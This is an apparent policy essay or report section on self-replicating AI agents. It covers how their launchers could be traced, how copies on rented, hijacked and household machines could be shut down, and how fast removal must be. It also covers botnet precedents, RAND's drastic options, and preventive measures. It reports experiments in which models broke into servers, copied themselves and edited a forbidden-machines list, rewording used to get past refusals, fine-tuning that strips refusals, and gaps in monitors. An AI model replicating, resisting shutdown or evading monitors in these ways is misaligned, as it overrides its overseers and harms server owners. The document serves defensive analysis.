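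Defenders would also need to share what they find. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others could pool their evidence. Without something like it, ten companies might each find one copy and believe they had dealt with an isolated break-in.

### Tracing the launcher

A launcher who stays in touch with an agent is easier to trace than one who cuts contact. To send new orders, read reports or collect money, they have to connect to the agent or to something it uses, and each connection creates another record. In 1986 the astronomer Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into a laboratory in California, a method that depended on the hacker coming back.

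Running an agent for a long time also gives people more chances to make mistakes. In a campaign described by Pasquini and colleagues, the attacker accidentally left logs and settings exposed, and investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks learned from them which model and harness the attacker was using. Collecting profits is risky too. Researchers studying Spore.fun could follow its agents' payments on a public blockchain, and police could do the same until the money reached an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

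Someone who releases an agent and never contacts it again leaves no later communications to trace. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI-driven malware to need little or no contact with its operator, which removes one of the usual ways of finding the person responsible. Investigators would have to rely on traces from the release itself, such as the first cloud account and the first payment.

Those traces can disappear. Kutscher says that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, while some intruders have stayed hidden for nearly 400. If an agent went undiscovered for 122 days, the median for espionage, a 90-day log would be missing the first 32 days, when the launcher was most likely to have been involved. Payment records usually last longer than logs.

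The copies may contain some evidence of who launched them. In Air and colleagues' chain of four machines, every copy received the original instructions, so an investigator who captured the last one could have read what the launcher wrote. The text might reveal the launcher's language, aims or writing habits, but it would rarely be enough to establish who the launcher was.

The public learned whose agents had attacked Hugging Face when the company that started them came forward. Elastic dates this to 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Someone who had released an agent on purpose would have strong reason to stay silent.

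## How would it be shut down?

Somebody can always switch off a single copy, because every copy runs on a machine that has an owner and needs electricity. Shutting down a whole population is much harder, because the machines may belong to thousands of strangers in dozens of countries, most of whom won't know they are hosting a copy. The difficulty depends mainly on where the copies run and how fast they make new ones.

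### Files-only copies

A files-only copy is the easiest to stop, because it can't act without a model. The model's provider can close the account within seconds under its terms of service, without going to court. The server, the text files and any money in the agent's wallet remain, but the agent can no longer use them.

A releaser can write the harness to switch to another provider when the first one refuses. An agent with accounts at five providers keeps running until all five cut it off. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. Providers could raise that chance by warning one another. But if the harness can also fall back on an open-weight model running on a rented GPU, cutting off all five accounts won't stop the agent.

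Providers also have to avoid cutting off honest customers. Suppose a provider serves a million legitimate agents and 1,000 loose ones, and its filter catches 99 per cent of the loose agents but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. Acting on every flag would stop 990 loose agents and 10,000 legitimate ones. The provider would probably want a person to check the flags first, which takes time.

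OpenAI has tried to shorten that time for agents it runs itself. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI adopted after the attack on Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the agents' recorded reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. It says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Without that monitor, the agents operated on the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time during those days but had not noticed them.

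Automatic shutdown depends on a monitor detecting the agent. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring, half of 40 simulated attacks were never detected in ten trials, and only eight of the 40 were detected every time. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. It could help a company control its own agents, but someone who releases an agent on purpose wouldn't install it.

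### Full copies on rented machines

When a full copy runs on a rented server, the hosting company is the one that has to shut it down. Its contract normally allows it to suspend a customer who breaks the rules, and a court can order it to do so if it refuses. The company doesn't need the agent's passwords, because it controls the machine from outside. Shutting down the server doesn't affect copies at other companies, backups the agent has stored elsewhere, or any money it holds.

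The number of companies involved can grow quickly. In the four-machine chain run by Air and colleagues, three companies hosted the machines, which were in four countries. If one company had ignored a request to suspend its machine, investigators might have had to go to court in a country where they had no authority.

Hosts would also do better to suspend their copies at the same time. If one does so on Monday and another on Wednesday, the remaining copies have two days to notice that the others have gone silent and rent new machines elsewhere.

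Cutting off the money is slower, but it can affect many copies at once. Banks can freeze accounts, and companies that issue dollar-backed cryptocurrencies can usually freeze the coins in a particular wallet. Nobody can do that with bitcoin, although an exchange can refuse to convert it. A copy with savings that nobody can freeze keeps running until it has spent them.

### Full copies on hijacked servers

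The owner of a hijacked server has the right to delete the agent's copy running on it but usually doesn't know the copy is there. A security company that finds the copy generally can't delete it, because breaking into someone else's computer is illegal in most countries, even when the aim is to help. The company has to tell the owner and hope for a response.

Police can sometimes act without waiting for an infected computer's owner. Since 2016, American court rules have allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of infected computers in many districts at once. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used such warrants to delete PlugX, a spying program, from more than 4,200 American computers. That operation relied on PlugX's built-in command to delete itself. An agent might have no such command, and an American warrant doesn't authorise the FBI to delete it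 from servers in other countries.

Whoever cleans an infected machine should avoid relying on software running on it. The agent in the Toronto experiment removed its target from a list of forbidden machines, and an agent with full control of a server could likewise disable a security program. It is safer to disconnect the server from outside, wipe it and reinstall everything. Once disconnected, a full copy keeps running until the wipe, but it can't spread or spend money. The owner also has to change any stolen passwords and fix the weakness that let the agent in, or another copy may soon get in.

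Most copies in the Toronto design depend on a few captured GPUs, which defenders could target. In a network where 5 of 33 machines have GPUs, cleaning those five would leave all the other copies without a model, unless they could reach a GPU elsewhere. The defenders would have to finish before the copies captured replacements.

Another proposal would let someone disable the chips remotely. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only while they hold a valid operating licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass. Even then, licensing would not affect ordinary chips that people already own.

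### Household devices and decentralised hosting

Small copies on household devices would be the hardest to remove. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be "challenging to shut down" because it would have no central point to switch off. Authority over the devices lies with their owners, who may number in the millions and have little idea what software a TV box runs. Manufacturers could send out a fix and internet providers could block some of the traffic, but both would have to know what to look for.

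Even owners who try to clean their devices may fail. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that when an owner removed the malicious software from a TV box, the box reinstalled it at the next restart from a protected part of its storage, where the manufacturer had put it. An agent that arrived over the internet would need considerable skill to hide itself that deeply, but many owners wouldn't even try to delete it.

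Splitting a model across several cheap devices makes each copy more fragile. In Zhou and Freeman's test, 15 boxes each held one part of the model, so losing any one of them would have stopped it. If each owner has a 5 per cent chance of unplugging the box on a given day, the chance that all 15 stay on that day is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. An agent could keep spare boxes, but then it would need more devices for each copy.

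If an agent runs on decentralised hosting, investigators may not know which machine's owner to ask to shut it down. In these networks, many people rent out spare computing power, and shared software assigns the work without a company in charge. Owners can switch off their machines, but they can't see what they are running if the machines use sealed chips like those that hosted Spore.fun. Moltbunker advertised hosting of this kind for agents in early 2026, though it may have been a cryptocurrency scam and not a working service.

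| Where the copy runs | Who must act | On what authority | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's model | Model provider | Terms of service | Files, server and money; the agent may change provider |
| Rented machine | Hosting company | Contract or court order | Copies at other companies, backups, money |
| Hijacked server | Owner, or police | Ownership or a warrant | Copies elsewhere, stolen passwords, unrepaired weaknesses |
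| Household device | Millions of owners, manufacturers, internet providers | Ownership, contracts, court orders | Probably many devices that nobody checks |
| Decentralised network | Machine owners whom investigators may be unable to identify | Ownership | Anything on machines whose owners don't act |

### How fast must defenders remove copies?

A population grows only if its members make new copies faster than defenders remove them. With a doubling time of three days, one copy becomes two after three days, four after six and about 1,000 after 30, if nobody interferes. That is growth of about 26 per cent a day. To hold the numbers level, defenders must remove a share *r* of the copies each day such that

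1.26 × (1 − *r*) = 1,

which makes *r* about 21 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how fast the agent copies itself. If the population doubles every day, defenders must remove half of it daily. If it doubles every week, removing 9 per cent a day is enough, and if it doubles every month, about 2 per cent. The next table starts with 10,000 copies and keeps the doubling time at three days.

| Copies removed each day | Daily change in numbers | Copies after 30 days |
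|---|---|---|
| None | +26% | About 10 million |
| 15% | +7% | About 78,000 |
| 20.6% | None | 10,000 |
| 25% | −6% | About 1,800 |
| 50% | −37% | Probably none |

The population would keep growing if defenders removed 15 per cent of copies a day, and would slowly shrink if they removed 25 per cent. Removing 21 per cent a day, which is about the break-even rate, means disabling half of all copies within three days of their creation. If defenders found copies at Mandiant's median of 14 days and disabled each one immediately, the population would still double about every four days.

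These figures assume that the agent never runs out of machines. In practice, as it spreads, more of the machines its copies find will already be occupied. In the simplest model, growth slows in proportion to the share of suitable machines already taken. Once the agent occupies half of them, removing about 11 per cent of copies a day holds the numbers level. Removing only 5 per cent a day would leave the agent on about 78 per cent of the machines indefinitely, because new copies would keep moving into machines that defenders had cleaned. Fixing the weakness is therefore much more useful than deleting the copy, since a repaired machine is no longer available to the agent.

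### Why the last copies are so hard to remove

Removing nearly all the copies is far easier than removing every one. Suppose that defenders attack a population of 10,000 in one coordinated operation and that each copy has a 99.9 per cent chance of being caught. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching them all is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,

or about 0.005 per cent. On average ten copies survive. With a doubling time of three days and no further interference, those ten become 10,000 again in a month. To have an even chance of catching every copy, defenders could afford to miss only about one in 14,000.

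Copies that survive a big shutdown operation don't always recover, because a small population can die out by bad luck. If defenders keep removing copies at 90 per cent of the rate at which they reproduce, each survivor and all its descendants have a 90 per cent chance of eventually disappearing. If ten copies survive, the chance that this happens to all of them is about 35 per cent. Continuing to remove copies after a big operation therefore helps a lot, even if the removal rate is slightly too low to stop growth.

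The last copies are likely to be on the machines that defenders find hardest to see or reach, so the removal rate will probably fall as the population shrinks. A dormant backup on a disk, for example, sends no network traffic to detect. Defenders might never know whether they had removed every copy, and would have to keep looking after the agent seemed to be gone.

### What happened to three botnets

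Police and companies have long experience of disabling software on machines that they don't own. Three cases show how far they have got.

The Conficker worm infected 10 million computers, which received their orders through internet addresses. The worm generated new addresses each day, 250 in its early versions. In early 2009 a coalition that included Microsoft began registering those addresses before the criminals could. The criminals then released a version that generated 50,000 a day, and the coalition persuaded organisations that manage internet addresses in more than a hundred countries to help block them. This largely cut the criminals off from their botnet but didn't clean the computers. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million were still infected and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

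Conficker's fall from 10 million infected machines to one million in six years is a net removal rate of about 0.1 per cent a day, roughly 200 times too slow to hold back a population that doubles every three days. The comparison is harsh, because Conficker was doing almost nothing by then and owners had little reason to act. But it suggests how slow removal is when nobody makes a serious effort to reach each machine.

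Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, authorities in eight countries seized several hundred servers at the same time, and Ukrainian police arrested two suspects. German police then used the seized servers to send the infected machines an update that deleted Emotet in April. The takedown was about as complete as such operations get, but criminals had Emotet running again by November, partly by installing it on computers that another botnet already controlled.

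The newest case, from autumn 2026, is XCPE, the botnet of TV boxes with the self-restoring software. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes how the botnet secretly rented out the owners' internet connections and committed advertising fraud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) says the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong deliberately built the botnet to make money. Google took legal action to bring down the domains and servers that controlled the boxes, and banned the company from building certified Android devices. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) reports that security firms worked with Japan's National Police Agency, and that the devices were in more than 200 countries and territories.

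| Botnet | Machines infected | What defenders took | What remained or came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | About 10 million | The addresses it used to receive orders | Nearly a million infected machines after six years |
| Emotet | More than 1.6 million | Several hundred servers; police also deleted it from machines | Running again within ten months |
| XCPE | More than 1.3 million | Control domains and servers | Malicious software still in the boxes; too early to judge a return |

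The 1.3 million figure may be far too low. Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient helped with the operation, called it "highly conservative", according to Krebs on Security. Experts involved also expected the takedown to cut the criminals off from more than 10 million other devices they had infected in other ways.

Defenders weakened Kimwolf, another TV-box botnet, without seizing its servers. It had spread through a flaw in services that rent out home internet connections. After Synthient published its research in January 2026, dozens of those services fixed their networks. Kimwolf broke up into much smaller pieces, and its attacks became far easier for network operators to handle. Closing the route a botnet uses to spread can therefore work well even when nobody can clean the devices, and this is probably the better model for dealing with loose agents.

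### Where the comparison fails

In all three operations in the table, the infected machines depended on commands sent from elsewhere. The XCPE software, for instance, kept a permanent connection open to its operators, according to IntelFusions. Once Google had taken the servers, the machines received no more commands, so the software left on them hardly mattered. But a full copy of a released agent includes its goal and its model, so seizing the server it came from wouldn't stop it. Defenders would have to disable every copy, as Air and colleagues point out.

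An agent could also respond to a takedown without human help, by finding new hosts, changing its methods and abandoning a compromised wallet. Emotet, by contrast, came back because people rebuilt it, and the arrests were meant to discourage that. Arresting the person who released an agent would not affect copies that never contact that person.

In other ways, agents would be easier to suppress than botnets. Emotet could run on almost any office computer, while an agent that carries its own model can run on far fewer machines. A copy also takes far longer to install. And because copies may share the same harness, a flaw in it could let defenders disable many at once, if the law allowed that and the agents hadn't already rewritten the harness.

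A releaser could include a central server to send out improvements, as most botnets have, but whoever seized it could use it to delete the copies. Leaving out the server makes the agent harder to shut down but prevents the releaser from repairing it, so a bug that stops one copy may stop them all. Defenders can't rely on such a bug, since an agent good enough at programming might repair itself.

### RAND's last resorts

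Governments might consider much more drastic measures if an agent threatened very large numbers of people. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for RAND, an American research organisation. The report assumes an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and poses an imminent and catastrophic danger. Vermeer considered only options with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

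The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could create 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

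Those explosions could wreck power grids, and people would need the grids more than an AI with protected hardware and backups would. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. If the targets were a few known data centres, cutting off their electricity would be far better. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

Shutting down the internet sounds milder, but nobody has a switch for it. Vermeer considers three ways to try:

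- **Stop the routing.** The large networks at the core of the internet could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all of these networks, and many are foreign.
- **Stop the address book.** Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers that help turn names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve are American. Because other computers keep copies of the records, most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an agent could simply use the numbers.
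- **Disconnect the cables.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, active or planned, besides satellites and private networks.

Any of these would disrupt banking, emergency services and industry without deleting any copies, and people would then have to organise the clean-up without the internet. Files-only copies would stop as soon as they lost contact with their provider, but full copies would keep running and could resume spreading when the connection returned. A global shutdown would therefore work best against files-only copies, which are also the easiest to stop by other means.

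### Agents that hunt agents

Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other AI tools. He considers this highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other two. One version, called "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. It would also be a deliberately released replicator, and it would slow down the machines of everyone it was meant to protect. A built-in off switch would help to end the infestation afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

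The other version, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. It would have a large advantage in computing power, because governments could run it on whole data centres while the rogue AI would have only stolen machines. But Vermeer thinks it may be impossible to give the hunter enough freedom to win while keeping it under human control.

The Welchia worm suggests that a program released to remove a self-replicating agent could itself cause harm. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia to break into computers, remove the harmful Blaster worm and install Microsoft's patch. It removed copies of Blaster, but its search for more machines generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks Blaster had spared, and network operators then had to deal with both worms.

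A safer design would keep the hunting agent on networks whose owners have agreed to it. Each company could use one to search its own machines, and the agent wouldn't need to break in or copy itself. This avoids the legal problem and most of the danger, but it leaves out the machines whose owners aren't paying attention. Police with a warrant might be able to use such an agent on some of those.

### Planning for an emergency

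Vermeer's analysis deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to particular data centres. For the weak agents that seem most likely to come first, those measures matter far more than anything the analysis covers. He argues that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis, so that many partners could respond quickly and locally in place of a single destructive response.

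RAND's *Infinite Potential* gives some idea of how a government might begin. It describes a simulated meeting of senior American security officials who had to advise the president on a global cyberattack. In the second round, set about a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and damaging economies and armed forces, and nobody knew their motives. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because the answer would shape how other countries responded.

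At the rates discussed above, the number of copies could double every three days and grow fivefold in a week, so a government that waited that long for a firm attribution would face a much larger problem. If the release was deliberate, officials might also find that a citizen of a rival country had launched the agent and treat it as an attack by that country. Companies can remove copies without knowing who launched them, so a sensible plan would let them start while investigators were still working.

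Companies would have to do most of the practical preparation. Model providers need a way to recognise and block a particular agent across many accounts. Hosting companies need contacts at their competitors so that they can suspend machines together, and banks need a rule for when to make suspicious customers prove their identity. Whoever wipes a machine should first save a copy of the agent, because its instructions and memory files could help defenders find the others. None of these measures is unusual, and many would also help against ordinary criminals.

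### Beyond control, or just more malware?

Jeffrey Ladish, one of Air's co-authors, told The Guardian (quoted in Futurism) that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". He was referring to a model that copies itself onto thousands of computers around the world. AISI thinks the likely harm could range from a nuisance like a bad spam bot to costly cyberattacks, but it warns that autonomous replication may be "especially difficult to reverse".

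The experts in Live Science's report expect the models' size to limit such agents. On this view, a weak agent would be stopped in the same way as other malicious software. Security companies would learn to recognise it, system owners would fix the weaknesses it used, and hosts would close its accounts. Current open-weight models make many mistakes even on undefended networks, so their copies would probably struggle to reproduce once people were removing them.

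The two sides disagree less than it seems, mainly about whether defenders could keep the number of copies low. "Contained like other malware" has rarely meant that every copy disappeared, as Conficker and Emotet show, and Ladish could be right that nobody would be able to remove the last copies of an agent that did little damage. Defenders could probably keep the number low for agents using today's open models on rented or hijacked servers, because suitable machines are scarce and a few companies control many of them. Their success is much less certain on household devices, where almost nobody could remove a fifth of the copies every day.

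Conficker slowly faded as people replaced their old computers, because it never gained the ability to infect the new ones. Agents might not fade in the same way, since a few surviving copies could switch to a better model when one came out. A population that defenders had suppressed for years might then start to grow again.

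## What could stop a release or limit it in advance?

Defenders may never remove the last copies of a loose agent, so it would be much better to prevent the release or make it fail early. Each barrier that might do so stops some releasers but hardly affects others.

### Models that refuse

The table shows how often each model refused when Air and colleagues told it to break into a server and install a working model there. The last column counts refusals as failures.

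| Model | Refused | Succeeded, out of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 62% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 27% |

OpenAI's models refused more often with each release, while Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the test, refused only one time in ten. If GPT-5.4 had refused as rarely as Opus 4.6 and done as well in the extra runs as in the others, it would have succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, twice as often as it did.

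A person who is refused can ask again. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 56 per cent chance of refusing each time, it would refuse five times in a row only about 6 per cent of the time. Real answers aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request will often refuse the same wording again, but Air and colleagues found that different wording could change the answer. Each attempt on a company's model also leaves a record, and the company may close the account. Refusals therefore work best against a casual releaser who wants to use a leading model through its provider.

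Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop someone who has downloaded its weights, the file of numbers that stores both its skills and its habit of refusing. Anyone with that file can train the model a little more so that it loses the habit but keeps most of the skills. In 2023 researchers did this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Only one person has to do it, because they can share the altered model with everyone else.

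A developer could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered out texts relevant to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted a good deal of later training meant to restore that knowledge. Filtering seems promising for pathogens, but it would do little to prevent self-replication, which relies on ordinary programming skills.

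### Publishing the weights

A developer has the most influence over a deliberate release before publishing a model's weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, says that publishing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment. It also tells testers to allow for further training by an attacker. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested for this by training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

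That kind of test suits this scenario because it doesn't rely on refusals. But it covered biology and cybersecurity, neither of which is quite the same as replication, and it couldn't anticipate every harness that people would write later. OpenAI accepts that a single round of tests gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. If someone writes a much better harness for a hosted model, the company that hosts it can test the model again and add safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can also retest it, but can't do much about the result. The Toronto worm's harness, for example, didn't exist when the developer published the model that the worm used.

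A developer can't recall a model after its weights are published. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta could ask websites to take the file down, but it couldn't delete copies from people's computers. A licence that forbids harmful use doesn't help much, since a person willing to hijack servers will also ignore its terms.

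Open-weight models have large benefits. Businesses can run them without sending their data to another company, and scientists can study their inner workings. Almost everything known about full copies comes from experiments on these models. Hugging Face also needed one to investigate the attack on its systems, after commercial models refused to help. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

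One country's restrictions would also have a limited effect. Most of the models that have copied themselves in experiments came from Chinese companies, and an American rule would not stop those companies from publishing more. In any case, Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the White House's AI framework leaves open-weight models out of federal security review. If that is right, the review omits the models that a releaser could download.

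Withholding the weights of new models altogether would stop almost anyone who can't train or steal a capable model, which includes nearly every hobbyist and most criminals, but it wouldn't affect models whose weights are already public. As a compromise, a developer could offer a new model online for some months before publishing its weights. The developer could then see how people misuse the model, and defenders would have time to fix the flaws the model can find.

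### How Anthropic dropped replication from its thresholds

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the steps they will take if a model has them. Under Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, early signs of autonomous replication would trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and the theft of weights.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more tests, and the company would prepare stronger safeguards faster but would not have to apply them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and it no longer believed that replication at the levels it first considered called for ASL-3.

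Then, as Air and colleagues note, Anthropic's complete rewrite of February 2026 removed replication from these thresholds. The July 2026 version has four:

- helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- helping well-funded teams to develop new ones;
- AI systems in sensitive positions that could commit sabotage;
- AI that automates research, above all research on AI itself.

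Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because, if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. This explains why Anthropic weakened its unilateral promises, but not why it dropped replication in particular, and the changelog gives no separate reason for that.

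Anthropic dropped the threshold in the same month that it released Opus 4.6, the best performer in Air and colleagues' tests. The timing looks awkward, but keeping the threshold might have changed little in practice, because Opus 4.6 can't copy its own weights while they stay on Anthropic's servers, and ASL-3 protections were already in use for other reasons.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its first framework, from December 2023, tracked replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy. The 2025 version split up that category and made replication a *research category*, which the company studies but which doesn't by itself delay a model's release.

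OpenAI defines the ability as surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition covers deliberate release because it applies whether the model acts on its own initiative or on explicit instructions. It excludes anything that depends on abilities tracked elsewhere, such as hacking, so an agent that breaks into servers would fall at least partly under the cybersecurity rules.

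OpenAI decided not to track replication because its account of how replication would lead to harm was not yet mature enough. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Replication meets most of these criteria fairly well. RepliBench measures parts of it, and the last copies of an agent may be impossible to remove. Severity is the hardest criterion to meet, because OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even the worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya would have cost about $100 billion. OpenAI's decision is therefore defensible under its own criteria, although those criteria exclude a lot of serious damage.

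OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a much lower threshold for harm. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident; NotPetya caused about ten times that much damage. One example in its highest tier for loss of control is a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

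That tier also describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. This may be the wrong capability level to watch for danger, because models far below it have copied themselves in laboratories. However, none of them did so against active countermeasures, which might require much greater ability.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the framework's standard for high-risk models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI now considers the framework out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced the new rewrite in August, after the breach and after finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. The company also required new monitoring for its most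 capable training runs, which uses about 20 per cent extra computing. Someone who deliberately launches a downloaded model has no reason to add such monitoring.

Other developers treat replication as a main risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, makes it one of seven areas with warning levels. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until the risk falls. Tests that ended in July 2025 placed most of 18 open and closed models in the green zone for self-replication, a few reasoning models in the yellow zone, and none in the red. The framework does not bind other Chinese companies, including those whose models a releaser would be most likely to use.

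### The employee who leaks a model

Company frameworks could still stop a particularly dangerous kind of release, in which somebody steals a leading model's weights and launches a full copy. The relevant measures are encryption, limits on who can reach the weights, and rules that require several people to approve access.

In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons risk at that level came from many people using unguarded models, so the few employees able to steal a model would add little to it. This reasoning is weaker for self-replicating agents, since one employee who leaked the weights could make them available to everyone. For AI that automates research, Anthropic now recommends that the industry guard against any malicious insider, including the chief executive, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard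 regardless of what competitors do.

### Who is renting the computer?

The law requires banks to check who their customers are, but it mostly lets cloud companies decide how much to check. Cloud companies often check only a payment card and an email address.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large AI models. It had not adopted the rule by the middle of 2025. The proposal would have done little about a loose agent, because it didn't cover American customers and its reporting requirement wouldn't apply to a copy running a small model on one rented GPU. The EU has no general duty of this kind for cloud companies, although its NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires firms that register domain names to verify information about their customers.

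Identity checks limit an agent's growth more than they prevent its release, because whoever launches it can pass a check more easily than its copies can. The checks would work better if companies also limited how many machines a new customer could rent and asked for another check before raising the limit. Otherwise, one verified account could pay for hundreds of copies.

Strict identity checks burden honest customers and leave companies holding documents that criminals could steal. They also push privacy-minded customers towards companies that don't ask for identification and accept cryptocurrency, and a loose agent could move there too. Checking only GPU rentals would be a reasonable compromise, because far fewer people rent GPUs than ordinary servers and every full copy on a rented machine needs suitable hardware. However, a files-only copy could still run on the cheapest server available.

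### Labels for agents

No general law in the US or the EU appears to require agents to carry the digital identifiers that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose. The closest rules are about whether people know they are dealing with a machine. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that they make this clear, unless it is obvious. Since 2019 California has banned using undisclosed bots to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

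Neither rule would enable a server to recognise an agent. An agent might truthfully state that it is an AI and still have no owner anyone could contact. Identifiers would help more if each came from an organisation that had verified the agent's owner and could cancel the identifier, as with the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Even then, they would be a barrier only at services that refused agents without one.

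That might stop the open experimenters described earlier, who want their agents to trade, post and find customers on mainstream platforms, but it would hardly hinder an agent that runs on hijacked machines.

### Safer devices

Ordinary security works against agents that need to break in, whether states, criminals or fanatics released them, and defenders don't need to know which.

It also doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that each copy would produce *R* more before defenders removed it. If defenders secure a share *v* of the vulnerable machines, and the copies try machines at random, each copy produces *R* × (1 − *v*) instead. The population shrinks when that number falls below one, so defenders need

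*v* > 1 − 1/*R*.

If *R* is 2, securing just over half the machines is enough to stop the spread, and if *R* is 5, it takes just over 80 per cent. The share needed is probably higher, because an agent that can look for unsecured machines would spread more easily than one that picks machines at random.

Some laws make manufacturers partly responsible for securing their products. Since April 2024, Britain has banned internet-connected consumer devices that share an easily guessed default password. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

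These laws will take years to have their full effect because people keep old devices. They also don't protect against a manufacturer that acts in bad faith, like the one behind the XCPE botnet. To prevent an agent from running a full copy of a larger model, the priority should be securing servers with GPUs. There are far fewer of them, and their owners can usually afford good security.

### The Morris worm

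On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first worms to spread across the internet. He wanted to show that the network's security was poor, and launched it from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from. He meant the worm to use little computing time and do no damage.

Morris tried to limit the number of copies of his worm by having it check whether each computer already had one. But a defender could have kept the worm out by making computers falsely report that they had a copy, so Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check. Computers filled up with copies and crashed, costing each site between $200 and more than $53,000. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm,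 but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

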